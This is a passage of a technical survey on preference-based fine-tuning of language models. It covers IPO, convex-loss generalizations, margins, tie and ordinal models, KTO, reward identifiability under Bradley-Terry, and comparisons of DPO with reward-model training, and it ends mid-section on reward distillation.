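### IPO and the win rate

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the reward in the KL-regularized objective with a function of the choice probabilities:

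$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\, y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that generated the responses in the dataset, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as DPO's. But log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1, so raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% counts for more than raising it from 50% to 90%.

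Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets $\Psi(q) = q$. The reward becomes the win rate $P(y \succ \mu \mid x)$, which can't exceed 1. The optimal policy has the usual form, so for any two responses

$$\log \rho^*(x,y) - \log \rho^*(x,y') = \frac{P(y \succ \mu \mid x) - P(y' \succ \mu \mid x)}{\beta}.$$

A dataset contains the results of single comparisons, not win rates. Azar and colleagues show that a regression on the results has the same solution. Let $h_\theta$ be the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Each comparison enters the regression twice, once in each order, with a target of $1/\beta$ when the first response won and 0 when it lost. The two squared errors add up to $(h_\theta - 1/\beta)^2 + h_\theta^2$, which equals $2(h_\theta - 1/(2\beta))^2$ plus a constant. The IPO loss is therefore

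$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(h_\theta(x, y_w, y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The proof assumes that both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$, because a response's average result equals its win rate only in that case. Olmo 3's pairs break this assumption because they match a large model's response with a small model's. A developer can still minimize the loss on such data, but the fitted scores are no longer win rates.

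In the three-response example, suppose the compared responses come from the reference model. A's win rate is then 0.65, and B and C each have a win rate of 0.35. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio gap between A and B is 0.30 for IPO and 1.39 for DPO, so the IPO policy produces A 57% of the time and the DPO policy 80%. IPO would need a $\beta$ of about 0.22 to reach 80%, so a value tuned for DPO can't simply be reused for IPO.

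The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) calls IPO "preference model free". This is true in that the derivation assumes no formula for choice probabilities. But IPO still gives each response one score, so it can't represent cyclic preferences.

Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on small artificial problems. In one, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO favoured the fourth response. DPO favoured the first, apparently because the first beats the second 99% of the time. The loss functions alone don't explain this difference, because if every pair is equally common, a Bradley-Terry fit also ranks responses by their total wins, and the exact minimum of the DPO loss puts the fourth response first too.

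*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) extended IPO from fixed datasets to online training. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) reports that minimizing the IPO loss amounts to finding a Nash equilibrium through self-play if the policy keeps generating new responses to compare. The paper also adapts IPO to training under constraints.

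### One convex function

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) showed that DPO, IPO and SLiC (a 2023 method with a hinge loss) differ only in the convex function $f$ applied to $u = \beta h_\theta$. The table gives each function and its slope for a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide gap. The last two columns show the gap that minimizes the average loss when one response wins 60% or 99% of repeated comparisons.

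| Method | $f(u)$ | Slope at $u = 5$ | Fitted gap at 60% | Fitted gap at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ | −0.007 | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| SLiC | $\max(0, 1-u)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | +8 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

At a gap of 5, DPO keeps widening the gap, but very slowly. The hinge loss leaves the pair alone, and IPO pulls the gap back towards 1. (This version of IPO has a target of $h_\theta = 1/\beta$, twice the original one, so its $\beta$ is on a different scale.)

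Only DPO's function passes the test for a preference model. At a gap of 5, IPO's squared loss would give the observed choice a probability of $e^{-16}$, about one in nine million, even though the policy ranks the pair correctly. IPO's fitted gaps still reflect how often a response wins, since the gap for a repeated pair is $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of winning. The hinge loss gives the same gap to a response that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 99% of the time, so its fitted gaps show little more than which response wins more often.

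These differences are small at the start of training, when every gap is zero. Tang and colleagues show that any smooth $f$ then behaves like the squared loss, with a regularization strength of $\beta\,|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. The ratio is 1/2 for DPO and 1 for IPO, so DPO needs about twice the $\beta$ for the same regularization. In both cases, the regularization applies to responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty applies to responses that the policy generates. Tang and colleagues found that small changes in the regularization term could accompany much larger changes in the KL penalty.

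They then trained summarization models with six choices of $f$ and a range of $\beta$, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. All six gave similar trade-offs between quality and KL divergence and reached similar peak quality. The squared loss peaked at a $\beta$ of about 1, and most others at about 10. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the methods again performed about equally well, and choosing the right $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of $f$.

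Mohri and Zhong (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that the function matters more when a model has limited capacity to widen its gaps. They trained small adapters on the Anthropic dataset with a required margin of 1. DPO reached a ranking accuracy of 71.6%, IPO 94.5%, and a cubed hinge loss, which penalizes violations much more steeply, 99.7%. Human labels are too inconsistent for 99.7% to be plausible on new pairs, so these figures probably measure how well each loss fits its training data.

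A policy can reach zero IPO loss and still make the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, which is normal for KL-regularized training. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) explains, the target for the policy's log-ratio of chosen to rejected is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the chosen one. With $\beta = 0.25$ and the original IPO loss, training to zero loss divides this ratio by $e^2$, so the rejected response is still about 14 times as likely.

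### When the chosen response becomes less likely

IPO and the hinge loss, like DPO, depend only on the difference between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO therefore keeps the ratio between two responses' probabilities close to the reference model's without keeping the probabilities themselves close, so the chosen response can still become less likely.

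Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, replace the reward difference with

$$\min\big(r_\theta(x,y_w),\; -\alpha\, r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If the chosen response's reward is the smaller term, training raises that response's probability. Otherwise, it lowers the probability of the rejected response.

This changes the loss but does not give a valid preference model. With $\alpha = 1$ and rewards of 2 and 1, the logistic function would give the better response a 27% chance of winning and the other one 12%, which don't sum to 100%. BPO also loses the exact solution behind DPO. In the three-response example, the optimal policy makes both B and C less likely than the reference model does, but if an annotator chose B over C, BPO would push B's probability up.

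Raising the probability of the chosen response makes more sense in mathematics, where that response is usually correct. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, BPO averaged 46.7% accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 41.0% for DPO. The 11.7-point gain reported in the abstract is over the starting model, not over DPO. The improvement also depended on $f$. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the new margin added 5.0 points with the hinge loss, 3.5 with DPO's logistic loss and 0.8 with IPO's squared loss.

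### Margins

In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024), the loss requires a larger gap when the chosen response is much better:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - \Delta\big)\big].$$

The offset $\Delta$ increases with the difference between the two responses' quality scores, which may come from people or a classifier. When $\Delta = 0$, the loss is the same as DPO's. If each reward has Gumbel noise, $\sigma(u - \Delta)$ is the probability that the chosen response's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than $\Delta$.

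The probabilities of each response winning by at least the offset add up to less than 1, because sometimes neither does. The loss ignores these cases, so an offset distorts the gaps that DPO would learn from choices alone. If A beats B 80% of the time and every comparison has an offset of 1, the fitted gap rises from 1.39 to 2.15. The distortion is useful if the scores reliably indicate how much better A is and are comparable across prompts.

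Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and compared runs by reward and KL divergence. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all the runs that no other run beat on both measures used an offset. With 7,500 pairs, 66% of them did. The same sentiment classifier set the offsets and scored the results, so training with an offset used information that DPO did not. On summarization, where the offsets came from human ratings, training with an offset also had a higher average win rate than DPO against human-written summaries.

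Mohri and Zhong argue that some margin is necessary. They prove that a low loss can't guarantee correct rankings for models whose scores vary smoothly. Their counterexample is a pair of responses so similar that every available model gives them almost equal scores. Ranking the pair wrongly barely raises the loss but counts as a full ranking error. The theorem is correct, but it concerns the pairs for which a ranking error does the least harm.

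A large fixed margin would force apart responses that mean the same thing, so structure-aware DPO sets the margin to $\Delta = \tau\, d(y_w, y_l)$. Here $d$ is a distance between the responses, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and $\tau$ sets the scale. Responses with nearly the same meaning get a margin close to zero.

Mohri and Zhong tested this on 100 pairs of nearly identical responses.

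| Method | Final loss | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1695 | 1.70 |
| Structure-aware DPO | 0.003 | 6.32 |

They conclude that DPO stalled because it enforces a margin on synonyms, while their variant relaxes it. But DPO has no margin to relax, and the variant separates the synonyms more than DPO does. Its gap corresponds to a 99.8% preference for the chosen response, compared with 85% for DPO. A preference near 50% would be better for two responses with the same meaning, so the variant's lower loss reflects a more extreme preference, not a more accurate one.

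The results on ordinary data are more persuasive. On the most ambiguous fifth of UltraFeedback test pairs, structure-aware DPO ranked 70.0% correctly, compared with 59.0% for DPO and 65.0% for SimPO, a 2024 method with a fixed margin and no reference model. SimPO and structure-aware DPO had about the same average margin, so this comparison suggests that varying the margin helps. In a separate test on 200 prompts, an automatic judge preferred the structure-aware DPO response to the DPO response 58.5% of the time.

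### Ties

An offset leaves some probability unassigned, for cases in which neither response wins by enough. In 1967 Rao and Kupper treated these cases as ties, which turns a fixed offset into a complete preference model. With $\phi = e^\alpha$, where $\alpha > 0$ is the lead that a response needs in order to win,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \phi\, e^{r_B}},$$

and the probability of a tie is whatever remains after adding the two chances of winning.

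With the usual rewards of $\ln 4$ for A and 0 for B and C, and $\phi = 2$, A beats B 67% of the time, B beats A 11% of the time, and they tie 22% of the time. B and C, which are equally good, tie a third of the time. A tie is therefore direct evidence that the reward gap is small. With two-way labels, a developer can learn that the gap is small only from disagreement across similar comparisons.

Many datasets discard ties or force them into a preference, and either practice can bias the rewards. If a developer drops the ties between A and B, A's wins outnumber B's by six to one, and the Bradley-Terry model estimates a gap of $\ln 6$ instead of $\ln 4$. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a forced preference from a popular version of UltraFeedback, which marks one of two responses as preferred although GPT-4 scored both 8.5.

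TODO applies Rao and Kupper's model to DPO. For a clear preference, the loss is $-\log \sigma(u - \alpha)$, which is the DPO loss with a constant offset. For a tie, the loss is lowest when the two rewards are equal, so training pulls them together, whereas DPO would keep pushing them apart.

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on sets of 20,000 pairs with up to 30% ties, and TODO consistently predicted preferences better than DPO. It also did better when the training data had no ties. The tie loss plays no part there, so that improvement must come from the constant offset. The experiments counted two responses as tied when GPT-4 gave them the same score, so the number of ties depends partly on how coarse the scores are.

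### Ordinal ratings

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chosen response wins if its rating is higher:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{s} p(s \mid x, y_w) \sum_{s' < s} p(s' \mid x, y_l).$$

The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of the continuous version, in which every response's quality has a Gumbel distribution of the same shape. The discrete formula leaves some probability for ties (equal ratings), although the training data contain none.

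A distribution can express more than a single score can. Suppose A is equally likely to deserve a rating of 2, 4 or 9, B a rating of 1, 6 or 8, and C a rating of 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. The model can therefore represent some mild cycles. The cycle disappears if a developer averages each set of ratings into a single reward, because all three averages are 5.

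The model can learn from ordinary pairs, but these don't show what a rating of 7 means. Training on them pushes chosen responses towards the top of the scale and rejected ones towards the bottom. A second training method adds labels of good, normal or bad, each of which restricts a response to part of the scale, so the model can learn that both responses in a pair are bad. This method relies on annotators drawing the lines between levels in the same place for every prompt. A developer can label only some of the data this way and use plain preferences for the rest.

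Averaged over three benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 67.0, compared with 64.3 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek. The two started from different base models, so the lead may not come from the ratings. Adding the quality labels raised scores by only 0.3 to 1.0 points across four model sizes. The method produces a reward model, so a developer still has to train the policy separately.

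### Single responses marked good or bad

Some feedback doesn't come in pairs at all, such as a thumbs-up on one answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns from responses that each have a label of good or bad. Its name refers to prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the loss as

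$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(y)\,\big(1 - v(x,y)\big)\big],$$

where $w(y)$ sets the relative importance of good and bad examples and $v(x,y)$ is the value of the response to a person. For a good response, $v = \sigma(r_\theta(x,y) - z)$, and for a bad one, $v = \sigma(z - r_\theta(x,y))$. The reference point $z$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model, or equivalently the average log-ratio reward of the policy's own responses.

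KTO doesn't define a probability that one response beats another, so it isn't a preference model in the sense that Bradley-Terry is. It minimizes $1 - v$, rather than the $-\log v$ of a maximum likelihood fit to the good and bad labels, so the loss on any single example can't exceed 1.

A good or bad label shows whether a response meets a fixed standard, which a comparison can't do, but it doesn't rank two good responses. Developers often create such labels by splitting pairs, marking the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. The label then depends on the other response in the pair, as it does for the win-or-lose classifier that Sun, Shen and Ton proposed for reward models.

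*PIPA* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) treats the same task as maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution of good responses. That objective alone would leave the bad examples unused, so PIPA adds a prior constraint that links the distributions of good and bad responses.

To see how such a constraint can help, suppose a language model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and half of its responses are good. If the bad responses are A, B and C in proportions 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the good ones must be in proportions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because the two distributions have to average to the model's own. This calculation works only if the labelled responses are a fair sample of the model's output, which they aren't if a developer keeps only the best and worst.

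Li and colleagues show that DPO and KTO are special cases of PIPA with different constraints. PIPA works with pairs or single responses, and with labels on the individual steps of an answer. It improved results by 3% to 10% on GSM8K and MATH, two mathematics benchmarks, without requiring more training resources. Mathematics suits labels on single responses or steps unusually well, since a solution's correctness doesn't depend on what an annotator compares it with.

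## Whether the data determine the reward

The main theoretical objection to the Bradley-Terry model is that a preference dataset may not determine the rewards. If one response wins every comparison with another, the fitted gap between their rewards grows without limit, so no finite estimate exists. If nobody compares a response with the others, many rewards for it fit the data equally well. Hong and colleagues base their objection on uncompared responses, but unbounded gaps are just as common in preference datasets and need a different remedy.

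### Ford's condition

In 1957 Ford worked out when the Bradley-Terry model has a finite and unique maximum likelihood estimate, assuming each item has its own score. As Han, Luo and Xu (2026) explain in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, it has one exactly when one can get from any item to any other by following arrows drawn from the loser to the winner of every recorded comparison.

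| Recorded results | Arrows | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B four times, B beats A once, C has no comparisons | None reach C | A's lead over B is ln 4, C's reward could be anything |
| A beats B, B beats C | None leave A | Both gaps are infinite |
| A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Every response leads to every other | All three rewards are equal |

The condition requires that weaker responses sometimes beat stronger ones. A single labelled pair can't satisfy it, because one of the two responses has no win. Labels derived from one set of scores, such as GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback, can't satisfy it either, because the top response never loses, no matter how many pairs a developer forms.

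Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyze DPO under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy can set each response's probability freely. They show that training then drives the chosen response's log-ratio reward infinitely far above the rejected one's, for any positive $\beta$. The loss depends on $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios and keeps falling as this product grows, so a larger $\beta$ can slow the growth of the difference but not stop it.

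If the estimated reward gap between two responses is unbounded, collecting more labels on that pair can fix it. When the true gap is finite, the worse response wins occasionally, and a single win is enough to make the estimate finite. These extra labels don't help determine the reward of a response outside the pair.

### A response that nobody compares

In the three-response example, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are $\ln 4$, 0 and 0, and $\beta$ is 1. Suppose annotators compare only A with B, as often as anyone likes, and A wins 80% of the time. The DPO loss then depends on the policy only through the ratio of A's probability to B's. It is lowest when that ratio is $(0.5/0.3) \times 4 = 6.67$. If C's probability is $c$, this leaves

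$$\pi(A) = \tfrac{20}{23}(1-c), \qquad \pi(B) = \tfrac{3}{23}(1-c),$$

and every value of $c$ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives the same loss.

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | DPO loss | Reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.870 | 0.130 | 0.500 | 0.833 |
| 0.08 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.500 | 0.916 |
| 0.20 | 0.696 | 0.104 | 0.500 | 0.845 |
| 0.50 | 0.435 | 0.065 | 0.500 | 0.305 |
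| 0.90 | 0.087 | 0.013 | 0.500 | −1.040 |

Only the policy with $c = 0.08$ is optimal. The last two policies are worse than the unchanged reference model, which scores 0.693.

Hong and colleagues prove this in general. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss and a response $y^*$ never appears in a comparison, we can construct a new policy by multiplying the probability of every other response by the same factor between 0 and 1 and giving the freed probability to $y^*$. This lowers the log-ratio rewards of all the other responses by the same amount, so the differences between them, and therefore the loss, don't change. A minimizer is therefore never unique if any response is missing from the data, and some responses are always missing because the number of possible token sequences is unlimited.

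In practice, which minimizer training reaches depends on the optimizer's path. Suppose training starts from the reference model and each response has its own logit (an unnormalized log-probability). Each gradient step raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Training therefore ends with probabilities of 0.741, 0.111 and 0.148 for A, B and C, which gives a net score of 0.891. This is close to the optimum only by luck, because training would produce the same policy however good or bad C was.

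A language model uses the same parameters for every response, so training on one pair also changes the probabilities of other responses. Fisch and colleagues study this in a simple policy that picks each word independently. If the chosen response is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat", DPO makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely at every position. Eventually the policy generates "cat cat cat" almost every time. The chosen response is then far more likely than the rejected one, as the loss requires, but both have probabilities close to zero. The chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are more alike.

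Real language models take word order into account, so they don't necessarily fail this way. But Fisch and colleagues also show that, when no response appears in more than one pair, the DPO loss approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses' probabilities go to zero and the chosen ones keep some probability, however small. A policy can thus have a near-minimal loss and still put most of its probability on responses that appear nowhere in the data.

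### How many comparisons are enough

To determine C's probability in the example, annotators only need to compare C with A or B. If B and C each win half of their comparisons with each other, the fitted gap between them is zero, and the optimal policy is the only remaining minimizer.

The same argument works for any number of responses. With unlimited labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, the loss on each compared pair is lowest only at the true reward gap, and gaps add up along a chain of comparisons. If chains link all the responses, the comparisons determine every reward up to a constant. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the constant. If some group of responses has no link to the rest, probability can move between that group and the rest without changing the loss.

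Hong and colleagues write that nobody knows a necessary and sufficient condition for uniqueness when there are infinitely many candidates. But the chain condition is necessary and sufficient for the idealized loss, with exact choice probabilities and finite rewards. The hard problem is estimating many rewards from a limited number of labels.

Han and colleagues give a bound for this problem. They treat the comparisons as an electrical network in which each comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1. For $n$ items whose true rewards lie in a bounded range, the error in the estimated gap between items $i$ and $j$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

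$$\sqrt{R_{ij} \log n} + \frac{(\log n)^2}{\lambda_2}.$$

$R_{ij}$ is the effective resistance between the two items, which falls as more or shorter chains of comparisons connect them. The spectral gap $\lambda_2$ measures how well connected the whole network is, and it is small if only a few comparisons connect two large groups. The bound applies if $\lambda_2$ grows faster than $(\log n)^2$.

For example, 100 comparisons of A with B and 100 of B with C give a resistance of 0.01 between A and B and 0.02 between A and C. The comparisons through B provide evidence about A and C, but such indirect evidence gets weaker as the chain gets longer. Adding 100 direct comparisons of A with C lowers the resistance between them to 0.0067.

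If a developer chooses pairs at random, all the estimated reward gaps become accurate as the number of responses $n$ grows, as long as the average number of opponents per response grows faster than $(\log n)^2$. With 1,000 responses to a prompt, $(\log n)^2$ is about 48. Typical preference datasets have only one opponent per response, so a trained policy has to generalize from one response to another.

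Generalization changes the condition for uniqueness. In the regression version of the Bradley-Terry model, the weights are unique if the feature differences between compared responses span the feature space. In the three-response example, if the only feature is correctness and only A is correct, comparing A with B gives correctness a weight of $\ln 4$. C then gets its true reward of 0, even though nobody has compared it with anything.

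Hong and colleagues' proof doesn't apply to such a model, because the model can't change C's reward without changing others. But such a model is closer to a large language model, which may have billions of parameters and be trained on far fewer comparisons. Those comparisons are too few to determine all the parameters, so many settings fit equally well. The starting point, the optimizer and the decision to stop training early then determine which setting the developer gets.

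### Whether the energy-based model escapes

The uniqueness theorem for the Infinite Preference Model assumes that the data show how often each response is the overall favourite, which requires someone to have considered C along with A and B. The Bradley-Terry estimate is also unique when the data cover the responses equally well.

A fairer test gives both models the same incomplete data. A wins 80% of the contests between A and B, and B wins 20%. C is not in these contests, so it never wins. If a developer treats the winners as overall favourites, the Infinite Preference Model has a single best fit, in which C's reward is minus infinity. The resulting policy produces A 87% of the time, B 13% of the time and C never (the first row of the table above). This estimate is wrong, and its net score of 0.833 is lower than the 0.891 that DPO reached by gradient descent.

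The models differ in what they assume about responses that never win. The Infinite Preference Model gives them zero probability, while the DPO loss does not determine their probability. Zero is right for most of them, because nearly all token sequences are nonsense, and this is an advantage of the Infinite Preference Model. But it is wrong for a good response that the model generating the data happened not to write.

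A response's share of the winners also depends on how often it is generated. Suppose both responses in each pair come from the reference model, so the win rates are 0.65 for A and 0.35 for both B and C, as in the IPO example. A response's share of the winners is twice its generation probability times its win rate, so A makes up 65% of the winners, B 21% and C 14%. B's share is larger than C's only because the reference model generates B more often. A developer who treated these shares as a measure of preference would wrongly conclude that people like B better than C.

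EPA never fits the full Infinite Preference Model. It contrasts each winner with a few negatives, so the choice of negatives matters as well. Suppose each winner comes from a distribution $p_+$ and each negative comes independently from a distribution $p_-$. Shuffle one winner with its negatives $y_1, \dots, y_K$, and call the winner $y_0$. For someone who sees only the shuffled set, the probability that $y_i$ is the winner is proportional to $p_+(y_i)$ times the product of $p_-(y_j)$ over all the others. Dividing by the product of $p_-$ over the whole set gives

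$$P(y_i \text{ is the winner}) = \frac{p_+(y_i)/p_-(y_i)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K} p_+(y_j)/p_-(y_j)}.$$

A contrastive loss uses the same formula with $e^{r_\theta(x,y)}$ in place of the ratio. By Gibbs' inequality, the loss is lowest when the two agree, so the learned reward is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)} + \text{constant}.$$

This equals the true reward, up to a constant, only if $p_+(y)$ is proportional to $p_-(y)\,e^{r(x,y)}$. The table shows what a model trained with this loss would learn in the three-response example with different winners and negatives. In every row except the first, all candidates come from the reference model.

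| Winners | Negatives | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall favourites | Each response equally often | 1.39 | 0 |
| Winners of pairs | Each response equally often | 1.13 | 0.41 |
| Winners of pairs | New samples from the reference model | 0.62 | 0 |
| Best of four | New samples from the reference model | 1.03 | 0 |
| Winners of pairs | Losers of other contests on the same prompt | 1.24 | 0 |
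| Winners of pairs | The loser of the same contest | 1.39 | 0 |

Only the first and last rows recover the true gaps of 1.39 and 0. The first row is the theorem's ideal case, but no one can sample every response equally often when the possible responses are unlimited. The last row, DPO, is correct because both responses were candidates in the same contest, so their generation frequencies cancel out. When new samples are used as negatives, the gap between A and B approaches the true value only as the winner is chosen as the best of more and more candidates.

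For each prompt, EPA adds responses taken from other prompts. If none of them could have been a candidate for the original prompt, the extra penalty goes to zero as their rewards go to minus infinity, and the ideal fit keeps the Bradley-Terry gap between the two real candidates. EPA and DPO then have the same target on the responses that annotators compared.

Hong and colleagues' proof against DPO also applies to the EPA loss. If a response never appears as a winner, a loser or a borrowed negative, a developer can raise its probability and scale down all the others by the same factor without changing any fraction in the EPA loss. Borrowing negatives shrinks the set of undetermined responses but always leaves some.

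Small samples can produce infinite reward gaps in both models. With one recorded winner, the exact fit of the Infinite Preference Model gives that response a probability of 1 and every other response a reward of minus infinity. With ten draws from the true distribution of favourites, there is a 16% chance that C never appears and gets a reward of minus infinity. With ten comparisons of A and B, there is an 11% chance that A wins them all, which makes the Bradley-Terry gap infinite. The uniqueness theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to the true distribution of favourites, not to a sample from it.

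### When DPO matches reward-based training

Because the data can leave some responses uncompared and some reward gaps unbounded, a developer may ask whether to use a separate reward model after all. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) compare DPO with the older two-step procedure of fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model and then training a policy against it. They first assume unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference model, with labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model. The results depend on whether the reward model can represent the true reward and whether the policy can represent the optimal policy.

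| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Both methods reach it | DPO reaches it, two-step training may not |
| Policy cannot | Two-step training finds the best available policy, DPO may not | Either may do better |

In the last case, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model and the policy have exactly corresponding limits.

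An artificial limit on the policy in the three-response example shows why DPO can fall short. Suppose the policy has to give B and C the same probability. It then can't match both the gap between A and B and the gap between A and C. DPO weights the errors by how often each pair occurs in the data, which gives A a probability of 0.799. The KL-regularized objective weights them by how often the policy itself makes them, and the best probability for A is then 0.803. The shortfall is tiny here, and Shi and colleagues prove only that one can exist, not that it is large.

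The two-step procedure has a clearer advantage when data are limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and both the reward model and the policy can represent the right answer. With $n$ comparisons, the error of DPO is at least on the order of $d/n$, while a reward model fitted to favour solutions with few features has an error on the order of $(k \log d)/n$. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, these are 0.1 and 0.0009, leaving out constants. DPO can't exploit the sparsity in the same way because a reward that depends on few features need not have a simple form when written in terms of the policy's parameters. The two-step procedure has this advantage only if the reward is sparse and the developer chooses an estimator that exploits the sparsity.

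Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a different condition. They argue that the two methods have equivalent objectives if and only if the optimal policy makes the chosen response in every pair more likely than the rejected one. This requires

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta},$$

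which fails if the reference model strongly favours the rejected response.

DPO's derivation doesn't require this condition. The equation linking reward gaps to log-ratios holds whichever response is more likely under the optimal policy. If the rejected response is much more likely under the reference model, it may still be more likely under the optimal policy, as in the earlier IPO example, but both methods have that same policy as their target. Shi and colleagues' proof that the methods agree when nothing limits the models doesn't require the condition either.

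Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO's gradients are too weak to correct a reference model that strongly favours the wrong response. But at the start of training, the weight on every pair is one half, whatever the reference model favours. The gradient weakens later because the policy has already moved a long way from the reference model, and the KL penalty is meant to limit that movement. Yang and colleagues are right that a low DPO loss doesn't mean the policy favours the chosen response. A developer who wants the policy to do so needs a different objective, such as Yang and colleagues' Constrained Preference Optimization, which adds this requirement as a constraint.

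### Which responses to compare

A developer who can collect new labels can reduce the problem by choosing better pairs. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a bound that covers DPO, IPO and several related methods. It assumes that some available policy $\pi^*$ minimizes the expected loss on every possible pair. Let $\epsilon$ be the amount by which the trained policy's loss exceeds that of $\pi^*$. Then, on average over prompts,

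$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) \le \sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{c}} + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon}{c}} + \frac{e^{M}}{2}\cdot\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon}{c}.$$

The constant $c$ measures the curvature of the loss, $M$ limits how extreme the log-probabilities can be, and $\kappa$ measures coverage. Coverage is good if reward errors on responses sampled from $\pi^*$ are not much larger than those on responses in the dataset. This holds if no response is more than $\kappa$ times as likely under $\pi^*$ as in the data.

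In the three-response example, responses from the reference model give $\kappa = 1.6$, because the optimal policy produces A 80% of the time and the reference model produces it 50% of the time. If the data contain only A and B, no finite $\kappa$ works, and the bound gives no guarantee. Small differences in token probability multiply over a long response. If the optimal policy makes each of 100 tokens 10% more likely than the model that generated the data did, the whole response is about 14,000 times more likely. Coverage can still be adequate if the reward depends on a few features that the data cover well.

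The bound is far too loose to predict errors. In the example, its assumptions require $M$ to be at least 10.1. With $\kappa = 1.6$, a curvature of 1/2 and an excess loss of 0.01, it allows a KL divergence of about 390, while the unchanged reference model is only 0.19 from the optimum. The bound is more useful for showing which quantities affect the error.

IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as the reward gap grows. Its curvature is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so when gaps are large, a big error in reward hardly changes the loss. In a small summarization experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better than the logistic one, but Tang and colleagues, who tuned $\beta$ separately for each loss, had found little difference. Agarwal and colleagues also found that leaving out the reference model made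 results slightly but consistently worse. The squared loss corresponds to a less realistic preference model, in which the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward gap.

Online DPO improves coverage by having the policy write new pairs for annotators to label during training. Shi and colleagues study a sampling scheme called PILAF. Some pairs consist of two responses from the current policy. In the others, one response comes from a version of the policy pushed further from the reference model, and the other from a version pulled back towards it:

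$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}.$$

With the right mixture, the gradient of the online DPO loss approximates the gradient of the KL-regularized objective. The approximation gets worse if rewards vary widely or the policy's implied rewards are far from the true ones. Online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and two-step training when the reward model and the policy are limited in corresponding ways. But Shi and colleagues show that if only the policy is limited, even PILAF may perform worse than two-step training.

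### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no new labels and no sampling during training. A developer first trains a reward model $\hat r$ on the comparisons, then trains the policy so that its log-ratio rewards have the same gaps:

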